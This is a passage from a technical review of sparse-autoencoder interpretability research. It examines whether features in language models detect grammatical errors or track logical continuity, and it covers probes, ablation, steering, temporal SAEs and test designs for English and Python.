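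A fairer version of the test might therefore produce a few more successes. It probably wouldn't reverse the overall result, because in ten of the 13 phenomena the change on grammatical sentences was above the limit of 0.05. The one reported success is also uncertain, because none of the 13 phenomena met all three conditions in the detailed results for GPT-2, even though Hardy and Padó chose the layer that met the most conditions for each phenomenon.

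### Why a violation detector could have escaped the test

Hardy and Padó suggest three explanations for their negative result besides the absence of detectors. The sensitivity score may rank the wrong features first. The SAEs may not have learned the right features, or other features may have absorbed them. Or the information may be spread over several layers, while each ablation changes only one. Hardy and Padó ruled out another explanation, that a good detector was among the ablated features but was obscured by 14 worse ones. When they ablated only the top-ranked feature, grammatical sentences still changed too much in most cases.

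Another possible explanation is that a feature that fires on "disgusts" comes too late to lower the probability of that word. The model computes this probability from its activations at "casseroles" and earlier words. The two sentences are identical up to that point, so every feature has the same value in both. The feature can only affect the probabilities of the words that follow, here "Kayla" and the full stop. In "Many girls insulted herself", a feature that fires on "herself" can only affect the probability of the full stop.

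Ablating a perfect violation detector might therefore hardly change the probability of the ungrammatical sentence. It could even lower it, if the detector had helped the model predict further mistakes. The large changes that Hardy and Padó measured may come partly from features that were active before the error, which would also explain why grammatical sentences changed so much. One could check this by ablating the candidate features only from the wrong word onwards and measuring the probability of each later word separately.

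A model can therefore do well on BLiMP without a violation detector. To give "disgusts" a low probability after "These casseroles", it only has to represent that the subject is plural. Detecting the error afterwards is a separate task, and it is less clear why training would favour it. Li and Kim mention a theory that models might separate true from false statements because true statements tend to occur together in training texts, as do false ones. Grammatical errors may also tend to occur together, but Li and Kim leave open whether they do in training data.

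### A direction for grammaticality in the full activations

Li and Kim found much stronger evidence of a general distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in whole activation vectors. They took each sentence's vector from the last layer, usually at the final full stop. Their probe is a direction $\theta$, the average vector for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones. It classifies a new sentence with vector $x$ as grammatical if $\theta \cdot x$ is positive.

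In their first experiment, they built the probe from example sentences in linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, and tested it on all 67 BLiMP datasets. The examples did not come from BLiMP's templates, so the probe could not succeed merely by recognising a template. It succeeded on 9 datasets in Pythia-14M, the smallest of their 25 models, and on at least 27 in every other model, including 63 in Qwen3-14B.

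A probe can succeed by this measure with modest accuracy, since it only has to beat shuffled-label probes by five points. In a later experiment on the five models with the strongest results, probes averaged 66.6% accuracy on English, where guessing gives 50%, which is too low for a researcher to rely on a probe to judge a single sentence.

Li and Kim tested whether the direction was specific to particular rules by building each probe from a single BLiMP dataset and testing it on 40 datasets. A probe that had learned only about subject-verb agreement should have failed on negative polarity items. Excluding tests within the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2.2 percentage points on average at the end of the sentence, so the probes transferred across phenomena. They were still more accurate within their own phenomenon, by 6.6 points at the end of the sentence and 14.0 points at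 the word where the error appears. The direction therefore seems to combine a general part with rule-specific parts, and the general part is clearer once the sentence is complete.

Some of this transfer could come from similarity between the datasets, since the probes were more accurate when the sentences in two datasets had similar lengths and vocabulary. But after a statistical correction for this similarity, their accuracy was still well above that of the shuffled-label probes.

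### Ruling out probability and plausibility

In their reversed test, Li and Kim built probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. The test is demanding because $\theta$ would point towards improbable sentences if a probe tracked only probability. A probe like that, if it normally classified 66% of sentences correctly, would be right about 34% of the time after the reversal. In fact no model lost more than 3.19 points, and one gained 6.12. Strengthening the usual relationship, with probable grammatical sentences and improbable ungrammatical ones, also made little difference, with changes ranging from a loss of 2.61 points to a gain of 1.53.

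To test the effect of plausibility, Li and Kim used a set of sentences with plausible and implausible versions. In the implausible version, verbs have nonsensical subjects or objects in grammatical and ungrammatical sentences alike. A probe for general oddness built from plausible sentences should fail on the implausible version, where every sentence is odd. The grammaticality probes lost only 1.06 points of accuracy on average. Of the probes that succeeded on a plausible dataset, 90.2% also succeeded on its implausible counterpart.

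Grammaticality probes seldom transferred to other properties such as plausibility and truth (about 11% of trials, against 56% between grammatical datasets), and transfer in the opposite direction was equally limited, at 11.5%. Some overlap remains, so Li and Kim removed it mathematically. If $\phi$ is the direction for one of the other properties, the adjusted probe is

$$\theta_\phi = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

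For example, if $\theta$ = (3, 1) and $\phi$ = (0, 1), the adjusted probe is (3, 0) and no longer responds to anything along $\phi$. The adjusted probes performed almost as well as the originals, whereas little would be left after the subtraction if grammaticality were only a part of general acceptability. When Li and Kim instead subtracted the average direction of other grammaticality probes, the result could no longer distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, which shows that the method can remove a signal when it is there.

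A researcher could use the same subtraction to test a candidate SAE feature by removing the plausibility direction from the feature's encoder direction and checking whether the feature still responds to agreement errors.

None of these experiments changed the activations while the model was running, so they do not show that the model uses the direction. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences, such as which noun is the subject of which verb, in 32 models. The probes' performance on a model was not significantly related to that model's overall accuracy on BLiMP. The study also compared probe and model on individual sentence pairs where the correct choice depends on one particular link, such as that between subject and verb. In only 40% to 60% of cases, either the probe found the link and the model chose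 correctly, or both failed. These probes recover structure rather than grammaticality, but a probe for either can read information that has little influence on the model's output.

### How there can be a direction without a feature

The two sets of results are compatible because a direction in the full activations can add up information from many features. With the SAE's reconstruction written out, the probe's score for a sentence is

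$$\theta \cdot x = \sum_i f_i\,(\theta \cdot d_i) + \theta \cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \theta \cdot \varepsilon$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature *i* and $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Grammaticality could enter this sum in at least three ways.

Information about grammaticality could be spread over many features, with only a little in each. Suppose 100 independent, normally distributed features each average 1.0 on grammatical sentences and 0.9 on ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best cut-off on any single feature classifies about 54% of sentences correctly. The sum of all 100 features averages 100 on grammatical sentences and 90 on ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 5, and the best cut-off on it classifies about 84% correctly. A probe can use the sum, but a search for the best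 single feature would find none that does much better than guessing.

Alternatively, there could be a separate feature for each kind of error, for example one for agreement errors and another for misplaced negative polarity items. If their decoder directions all have a similar component along $\theta$, the probe responds to every kind of error, although each feature responds to only one. Some evidence suggests that models use different mechanisms for different rules. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) copied internal values from a model's run on one sentence into its run on a nearly identical sentence to see which parts of the model affect the next word. For filler-gap dependencies in Pythia 1B, the same few attention heads in the middle layers mattered across seven constructions, including questions and relative clauses.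 For negative polarity items, the parts that mattered differed across eight constructions.

Kumon and Yanaka tested how a model predicts the next word, not how it registers an error, so their result doesn't show that violation features are split in the same way. But it makes a single feature for all violations less likely, and suggests looking for one phenomenon at a time. Filler-gap dependencies, for which they found a shared mechanism, also gave the most selective ablation in GPT-2.

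Finally, the information could lie in the remainder $\varepsilon$, which no SAE feature can represent. One could separate these possibilities by applying the probe to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and $\varepsilon$ separately, then ranking the features by how much each contributes to the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. If five features supplied most of the difference, they would be good candidates for further tests, but if it took 500, no single feature should be labeled "grammaticality".

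The experiments are also hard to compare directly. Li and Kim read the last layer, whereas Hardy and Padó went no further than 85% of the way through each model. GPT-2 small is the only model that both used. Ablating the features also had to change the model's output in a particular way, which is a much stricter requirement than the probes' task of distinguishing two sets of sentences.

### Features for number, gender and tense

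SAEs do find features for narrower grammatical categories. The LinguaLens project combines SAE features with contrasting sentences and interventions to study many linguistic phenomena. Hardy and Padó describe its features as ranging from word forms to pragmatics, the use of language in context.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features that track grammatical categories in 23 human languages. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, and probes for categories such as plural, feminine and past tense in each language. For each probe, they found the 32 features that influenced it most. Up to half of these features were shared across languages for the same category. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

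Ablating all the features shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a small group of features carried most of the information the probes used. Some features were also shared between grammatical categories. The overlap was 40.6% for masculine and singular, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of categories, probably because many adjectives and pronouns mark gender and number together.

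Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether a model uses such features. They took pairs of sentence openings like "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog bites", and replaced a feature's value at the subject with its value from the other opening. They measured how far the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, averaged over 367 verbs, moved towards its preference after the other opening. In Gemma 2 2B, changing one plural-noun feature moved the preference 56% of the way to the singular in plural sentences, but only 26% of the way to the plural in singular sentences.

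In Pythia-70M, the smallest model studied, nearly all the relevant noun features were active on plurals and not on singulars, so the model may treat singular as the default. One feature was strongest on plural words for people and organisations, such as "farmers" and "governments", and another on plural words for objects, such as "lamps" and "kernels". Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B had fewer such features, and each had one dominant feature.

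A feature for plural nouns is a grammatical feature, but it does not detect grammatical errors. An agreement error depends on a combination of two words:

| | "disgusts" | "disgust" |
|---|---|---|
| "The casserole" | grammatical | ungrammatical |
| "The casseroles" | ungrammatical | grammatical |

A feature for plural nouns is active throughout the bottom row, which contains one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A feature for plural verbs is active throughout the right-hand column, which also contains one of each. Adding the two features doesn't separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones either. If the noun feature contributes *a* and the verb feature contributes *b*, the grammatical sentences have the sums 0 and *a* + *b*, and the ungrammatical ones have the sums *a* and *b*, so both pairs average (*a* + *b*)/2. To detect the error, the model has to compare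 the noun with the verb and write the result into its activations. A probe like that of Li and Kim must therefore rely on such a result and not on number features alone.

The table also shows how a number feature could be mistaken for a violation detector. If all the test sentences had plural subjects, as in "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", a feature for singular verbs would be active on every ungrammatical sentence and none of the grammatical ones, so it would have a high sensitivity score. If half the subjects were singular, its score would be about zero.

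Even labelling a feature with a grammatical category may overstate what it tracks. In German, "der" can mark a masculine subject or a feminine indirect object, so its form alone does not determine its gender. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) found ways to change a model's parameters so that it swapped one German article for another in a particular gender and case. The changes often affected articles in other genders and cases too. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations between words and contexts. They studied parameters, not SAE features, but the same question applies to a supposed feature for feminine nouns. It should respond to feminine nouns whichever article they take, and not to "der" before a masculine noun.

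### Errors in both code and prose

No published study appears to have tested the same SAE feature on grammatical violations in both code and prose. Hardy and Padó used only English sentences. The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did not fire on an English misspelling, but a misspelling is not a grammatical violation.

The closest evidence comes from transfer between human languages. Li and Kim built probes from English sentences and tested them on French, German, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese in five models. In the two Llama models, the English probes succeeded almost as often as probes built from the language being tested. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell sharply. A direction for grammaticality can therefore apply to more than one language, but this depends on the model, so a result for Python in one model might not hold in another.

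Their method could also be used for a first test on code. A researcher could build a probe from BLiMP and apply it to pairs of Python lines such as `return sum(prices)` and `return sum(prices]`, then build a probe from the Python pairs and apply it to BLiMP. Bracket errors are a reasonable starting point because, like agreement errors, they involve a mismatch with something earlier in the text. Each kind of closing bracket would need to be correct in some pairs and wrong in others. The Python set would also need some valid but improbable lines, to rule out the possibility that the probe tracks string probability.

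The same texts could then test single features. A feature that is more active at the wrong verb and at the wrong bracket, but not at improbable words in valid text, would be the first direct evidence for the full grammaticality explanation. If the probes transferred but no feature did, then in Python, as in English, the activations would contain information about errors that no single feature carries. If neither transferred, a feature that responds to syntax errors in Python should have only the narrower label.

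## Testing whether a feature tracks logical continuity

A step can follow from what came before in several ways, so the continuity explanation is several claims rather than one. Most published tests concern step-by-step reasoning in English, and the largest of these found no single SAE feature that tracks reasoning. Researchers have hardly tested continuity in code.

### Four kinds of continuity

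Each kind of continuity needs its own test texts. A text can stay on one topic, connect its sentences through a discourse relation such as cause or contrast, or draw a valid conclusion from its premises. In a program, a statement can use a value that an earlier statement set.

| Kind | Follows | Does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | "The clerk counted the coins. She locked the coins in the safe." | "The clerk counted the coins. Penguins lay their eggs on the ice." |
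| Discourse relation | "Anna was hungry, so she ate lunch." | "Anna was hungry, so she skipped lunch." |
| Valid inference | "All clerks are tired. Anna is a clerk. Therefore, Anna is tired." | "All clerks are tired. Anna is tired. Therefore, Anna is a clerk." |
| Program dependence | `a = 2`, then `print(a)` | `a = 2`, then `print("a")` |

Topic continuity is the easiest kind to measure. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of automated assessment of thought disorder, turns each sentence of a transcript into a vector and takes the cosine similarity of consecutive sentences. It also compares each sentence with the average of the whole transcript and with the average of the sentences so far. The same scores are useful for checking items that test other kinds of continuity. If the two versions of an inference item differ in topic similarity, that difference might explain a difference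 in a feature's activation.

The discourse pair needs two more sentences, because a feature for the word "skipped" would separate the two in the table. The added sentences use "but", which reverses which ending is natural. "Anna was hungry, but she skipped lunch" makes sense, and "Anna was hungry, but she ate lunch" is odd. All four sentences have the same topic, and each connective and each ending occurs once in a natural sentence and once in an odd one. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) also treats the things a text mentions and the relations between its sentences as distinct sources of information about coherence.

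Both versions of the inference item contain the same words, including "therefore", but only the first argument is valid. Some items should also have absurd conclusions, as in "All clerks are penguins. Anna is a clerk. Therefore, Anna is a penguin." This argument is valid too, so a feature that activates on the valid argument about the tired clerk but not on this one may be tracking plausibility.

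In code, a statement that depends on an earlier one nearly always repeats a name from it. But a line can repeat a name without using its value, as `print("a")` does when it prints the letter instead of the value of the variable `a`. In the eight-cell design, `return sum(prices)` and `return sorted(names)` both use values passed to the function, so a feature for dependence would be equally active on both. Comparing those texts instead tests whether a feature tracks relevance, meaning whether the last step suits the function's purpose.

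### Features active around reasoning words

The main positive evidence comes from *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026). They studied layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. To find words typical of reasoning, such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively", they compared how often each word occurs in DeepSeek-R1's traces and in ordinary written solutions to the same problems. They then removed words that are common in books and chose ten of the rest.

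Their ReasonScore measures how much of a feature's activity occurs around these words:

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\mathrm{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\mathrm{near}}}\,H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{\mathrm{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\mathrm{far}}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{\mathrm{near}}$ is the mean activation of feature *i* from two tokens before a reasoning word to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\mathrm{far}}$ is its mean activation everywhere else. The sums run over all features. $H_i$ is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one. The exponent $\alpha$, set to 0.7, controls how much $H_i$ matters.

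Suppose a feature accounts for 0.4% of all feature activation near the reasoning words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it is equally active around all ten words, its score is 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.003. If it is active around only two, $H_i$ is 0.30 and the score falls to 0.0007, and if around only one, the score is −0.001. The formula filters out features that respond to a single word, but a feature that fires on every word in the list would score very well.

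Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 highest-scoring features out of 65,536. They read examples for each and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with these features by adding each feature's decoder direction at twice its maximum activation. The table shows three of the features. Accuracy is based on a majority vote over four answers.

| | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy | Mean trace on MATH-500 |
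|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% | 93.2% | 3,900 tokens |
| Feature 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 4,100 tokens |
| Feature 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 4,700 tokens |
| Feature 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 3,600 tokens |

The abstract reports a 2.2% gain on benchmarks and 20.5% longer traces. On MATH-500, the accuracy figure comes from feature 4395 and the length figure from feature 16778. Feature 61104, which had the largest gain on AIME, made the traces slightly shorter on both benchmarks, so longer reasoning can't explain its effect.

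The accuracy gains are small in absolute terms. The 2.2-point gain on MATH-500 is 11 problems out of 500, and the 13.4-point gain on AIME is four out of 30. Galichin and colleagues had also chosen nine of the ten features for this comparison because they did best on MATH-500 in an earlier run, so some of the gain on MATH-500 may be luck.

Even a reliable gain would not show that a feature tracks continuity. A feature that makes the model more likely to write "wait" could lead it to check its work and find a mistake, even if the feature carries no information about whether the previous step was valid.

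A comparison of SAEs gives better evidence that the features are not pure token detectors. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with ordinary text. They then continued training it on reasoning traces, on the reasoning model's activations, or on both, and looked for features whose directions closely matched the 46. With ordinary text, they found no matches for either model. With the base model and reasoning traces, they found 4% of the 46. When they changed both the model and the text, they found 60% or 51%, depending on which change came first.

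The base model processed the same reasoning words in those traces, so a feature that only detected the words should have appeared in the base model too. The reasoning model may represent "wait" differently because the word now predicts a change of approach. The feature would then still be responding to a cue, though a richer one than the token's identity.

### Inserting tokens into ordinary text

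Ma and colleagues tested candidate reasoning features much more broadly. They used 22 combinations of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method, covering six models. One dataset contains difficult mathematics problems and the other general questions, both with the reasoning written out. The comparison texts came from the Pile. They cut every text to 64 tokens and took each feature's maximum activation over those tokens. In most combinations, they kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's *d*.

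For each feature, they then compared 500 ordinary texts with 500 others into which they had inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens and classified the feature by the largest effect. The last column gives the range over the 14 main configurations.

| Class | Effect of insertion | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | *d* of at least 0.8 | 23–66% |
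| Partially token-driven | *d* from 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | *d* from 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | *d* below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% |

Together, the first three classes made up 45% to 90% of the candidates in these configurations. Taking the best of eight results makes finding an effect more likely, but chance can explain only a few of the features, because with 500 texts in each group, a *d* of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero.

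The size of the effect is less certain. In the other eight configurations, the share ranged from 43% to 96%, and in Gemma 2 2B only 1% or 2% of candidates were fully token-driven. Ma and colleagues also report raw activations for layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B on the mathematics dataset. The mean activation was 416.5 on ordinary text, 549.8 after insertion and 558.3 on reasoning text, so insertion recovered 94% of the gap. But the medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so by that measure insertion recovered only 36%. A few features with very high activations may have raised the means.

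A feature that tracks reasoning in general should rank highly on both reasoning datasets, but in the Gemma 3 models the two lists of 100 top-ranked features shared only 11 to 32. Many of the candidates probably track the subject matter or style of one dataset.

Galichin and colleagues had trained one of the SAEs that Ma and colleagues tested. In that SAE, 77% of the candidate features from the mathematics dataset and 59% of those from the general questions responded to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues ranked features by Cohen's *d* rather than ReasonScore, so this doesn't directly test the 46 features, but it makes the cue-token explanation more likely for them.

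### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Inserting tokens can't rule out that a feature responds to a longer pattern of wording. Ma and colleagues therefore examined up to 20 of the context-dependent features from each configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, the texts that activated each feature most and asked it to guess what the feature detects. The model then wrote texts that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning in different words.

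A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as one if it activated the feature at less than 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds.

In the main configurations, the procedure classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature and rejected 236 with high confidence. It also rejected all 126 features from the additional models and rankings. Feature 163 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, for instance, was strongly active on directions to a ruined temple that listed what tourists "first need to" do and what they would do then, but almost inactive on a paraphrased explanation of how attention helps a model caption images. Another feature responded to advice on packing china "separately" and "individually".

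These examples are stronger evidence against the idea that the feature tracks reasoning than against the idea that it tracks continuity. Directions to a temple involve little inference, but their steps follow one another, so a feature for orderly sequences should fire on them. One could test this by keeping phrases such as "first need to" and "Then, they must" but making the steps unrelated: "To reach the temple, tourists first need to boil the rice. Then, they must renew the library card." If feature 163 stayed active, it would be responding to those phrases.

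The paraphrases challenge the continuity explanation more directly. One turns first-person reasoning about Jane, who has 7 stickers and gives away 4, into a plain account of the same subtraction. Each step still follows from the last, but the feature barely activates. Other paraphrases are less convincing. One replaces a plan for answering a question with statements about how machine learning benefits healthcare, and it isn't clear that much of the original reasoning remains.

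Three counterexamples also don't give an error rate. A feature that responded correctly to 95% of ordinary reasoning texts could still fail on three texts written to defeat it. Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature strictly and acknowledge that a feature may respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. They also acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, or stored in a form that no single direction captures. Their evidence is strongest against the claim that any one of these features tracks only reasoning.

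### Why a sparsity penalty keeps cues

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps to explain why SAEs might find cue features. They model the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and *a* is its strength. The vector *g* stands for everything that varies between different ways of expressing the reasoning. It is random and spread evenly over *n* directions, all perpendicular to each other and to the cue, and *b* sets its overall strength.

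The SAE in the theorem already has a feature for each direction and only has to choose the activations. Under an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best choice is to shrink the size of each coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and set any coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. A strong cue loses only a little of its value, but a component spread over many directions has only small coordinates, so the penalty can remove nearly all of it.

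The theorem bounds the expected energy (squared length) of the varied part that the SAE recovers, as a share of $b^2$:

$$\text{recovered share} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

The values below are for a penalty-to-signal ratio $\lambda/b$ of 0.4. The second column assumes that *b* is 1, so the SAE removes 0.2 from each coordinate. The last column comes from an exact formula in the proof.

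| Directions, *n* | Typical size of a coordinate | Upper bound | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 72% | 23% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5% | 1.2% |

With 100 directions, a coordinate survives only if it is at least twice its typical size, and only about 5% of coordinates are that large. A cue with a strength of 1 would keep a value of 0.8, or 64% of its energy, regardless of how many directions the rest occupied.

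Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. If the SAE keeps 10 coordinates and the varied part has 1,000, it recovers at most about 17% of that part's energy on average. The JumpReLU SAEs in their main experiments follow neither rule exactly, but their thresholds also remove small values.

The theorem assumes that the cue is the only thing all pieces of reasoning share. If the model also used a separate direction to represent that a step follows from earlier ones, that direction would be as stable as the cue, and the penalty would preserve it just as well. A continuity feature is therefore still possible, but the theorem shows that an SAE is unlikely to build one from varied activity unless the model has already combined that activity into a stable signal. The theorem also holds the SAE's directions fixed, although training can change them. Ma and colleagues present the theorem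 as motivation for their experiments rather than a full account of SAE training.

### SAEs that use the order of the text

A standard SAE receives one token's vector at a time. Attention has already added information from earlier tokens to that vector, but the SAE's training loss doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. Two 2026 papers introduce different methods that take this order into account during training, and both call the result a temporal SAE.

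Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the features for high-level information and train them to stay similar from one token to the next. They add a contrastive loss, whose main part is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

where $z_t^{(i)}$ lists the high-level features at token *t* of text *i*, *s* is cosine similarity and *N* is the number of texts in a batch. The loss is low when the features resemble those at the previous token of the same text and differ from those in other texts. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 within a text and 0.1 between texts gives a loss of 0.37. If the features never changed at all, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69, so the SAE can't succeed by making its features constant.

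Bhalla and colleagues joined four passages: a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The temporal SAE's most active features mostly changed at the joins and stayed fairly steady within passages, although some continued into later, unrelated passages. On another joined text, the top features of an SAE without the contrastive loss fluctuated from token to token and did not distinguish the passages. Probes trained on the temporal SAE's features were also better at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech.

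All of this is evidence about topic and context. In the invalid argument about Anna, the topic never changes, so a high-level feature could stay steady through the faulty conclusion. The contrastive loss discourages high-level features from changing abruptly at a faulty step, because the token before it belongs to the same text. A feature for breaks in logic would fit better among the other 80% of features, which this loss doesn't affect.

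Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, split each activation vector into a predictable part, which an attention layer builds from earlier vectors, and the remaining, novel part, which a standard sparse encoder represents. They based this design on measurements in two language models, where the vectors of 500 preceding tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current vector.

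To find out what each part captures, researchers separated the slow and fast changes in activations during simple stories. They then measured how closely different SAE codes (lists of feature values) matched each type of change, with 1 being a perfect match.

| | Slow changes | Fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Temporal SAE, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
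| Temporal SAE, novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In 50 stories written by GPT-5, the predictable codes were much more alike for two tokens in the same event than for two in different events. Standard SAEs tended to group tokens by word, for example putting every "and" together.

Lubana and colleagues also used sentences that are easy to misread at first. In "The old man the boat", the verb is "man" and the subject is "the old". They compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions like "The sailors man the boat". The relations between subject, verb and object stayed nearly the same across the two versions in the predictable codes, but changed considerably in the standard SAEs' codes. The predictable part therefore seems to represent some grammatical structure as well as events.

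The split suggests a test for logical continuity, but the test would need to control for string probability. A step that doesn't follow should be hard to predict from the context, so more of its activation should end up in the novel part. A rare word in a valid step would have the same effect. Without controls, a large novel part would be no better evidence of a logical break than high surprisal is.

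### Discourse relations and shuffled sentences

Researchers studying discourse relations have mostly looked for circuits, small sets of connections between a model's components that together produce a behaviour. In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 medium to choose between two endings for an opening such as "Bob is hungry". The ending "he goes to the canteen" is right after "so", and "the canteen is closed" is right after "but". The model chose correctly about 80% of the time.

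They then estimated how much each connection contributes. In a run with "but", they replaced the activation passing through a connection with its value from the run with "so", and measured how far this moved the model towards the ending for "so". They used gradients to approximate the effects of most replacements, which saved computing time. Circuits with about 0.2% of the model's connections recovered around 90% of the full model's preference. A circuit from a different task, predicting a person's name from earlier in the sentence, levelled off at about 50%, so connections that help predict words in general account for a large part of the effect.

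Miao and Kan built circuits for 13 relations and merged them into broader ones. The most general circuit kept only 137 connections and recovered less of the model's preference than the circuits for single relations or groups of related ones. This suggests that a feature for one relation, such as cause, may be easier to find than a feature for continuity in general. The circuits transferred well between schemes for labelling discourse relations, so they don't depend on one set of definitions. *For What Reason?* (2026) applies several interpretability methods to two relations, causation and antithesis.

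Because the experiment changes "so" to "but", the circuits show how a model uses a connective to predict an ending, but not whether it detects an illogical one. A feature for the word "but" could belong to such a circuit without activating on "Anna was hungry, so she skipped lunch". Pairs without a connective would test the logical relation more directly, as in "Bob was hungry. He went to the canteen."

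Another way to control for word choice is to shuffle a text's sentences, which keeps every word and changes only the order. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) compares sets of texts by their activation vectors in Qwen3.5-27B, read after a prompt about coherence. The difference between the vectors of shuffled and original texts grew as more sentences were shuffled, while a difference measured from token counts stayed near zero. The model's next-token predictions also shifted towards the word "incoherent", so its output carries some of the same information.

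Shuffling could be a useful check on single SAE features. If a feature fires on certain tokens regardless of context, its mean activation over a text is the same before and after shuffling, so any change in the mean must come from context. The change could still come from a jump in topic, or from a pronoun that now precedes the name it refers to. Shuffling can therefore rule out that a feature responds only to certain tokens, but it can't identify which kind of continuity the feature tracks.

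### Dependence between program statements

None of these experiments tests whether an SAE feature responds when one program statement depends on another. Galichin and colleagues trained their SAE partly on traces about code but measured steering on mathematics and science questions. Ma and colleagues used mathematics and general questions. Lubana and colleagues checked that their SAE reconstructs activations on code about as well as standard SAEs do. One of their stories ends with a girl typing a short Python program, but they didn't examine how its lines relate.

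The closest result on code is the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activation on `bar` depends on which function `bar` calls. A feature that tracked the dependence itself would also have to activate when the called function multiplies instead of adding.

A first test could start a short program with `a = 2` and end it with either `print(a)`, which depends on the first line, or `print("a")`, which doesn't, with other valid lines in between. In half of the items, the ending with quotation marks should be the one that depends on an earlier line, for example by looking up a value stored under the name `"a"`, so that the feature can't separate the two cases by quotation marks alone. Varying the number of lines in between would show whether the feature tracks a value across the program or only responds to a name repeated nearby.

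Researchers should measure the feature at the later statement, because its value at `a = 2` can reflect at most a prediction that some line will use `a`. A variable that is never used also breaks continuity, but this is only clear at the end of the program.

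## Switching features off and turning them up

A feature's activations don't show what the model uses it for, so researchers also test features by ablation, which switches them off, and steering, which turns them up or down. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) cites a finding that, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a quick estimate of a feature's contribution to the output predicted the effect of ablating it much better than the strength of its activation did.

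### Detecting one thing and promoting another

A language model predicts the next token, so a feature that recognises something is often most useful if it promotes what usually comes next. A feature that detects an unfinished `if` condition in Python might promote the colon. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature for forms of "contact" that makes Gemma 2 2B write "lenses", and one for forms of "enter" that makes it write "into". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports a looser link, in a feature that fires mainly on text about business and competition and promotes "war", as in "trade war" and "bidding war". *From Input to Output* (2026) proposes describing every feature by its inputs, its outputs and the function that connects them. For example, a feature might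 be described as turning mentions of cats into affectionate language.

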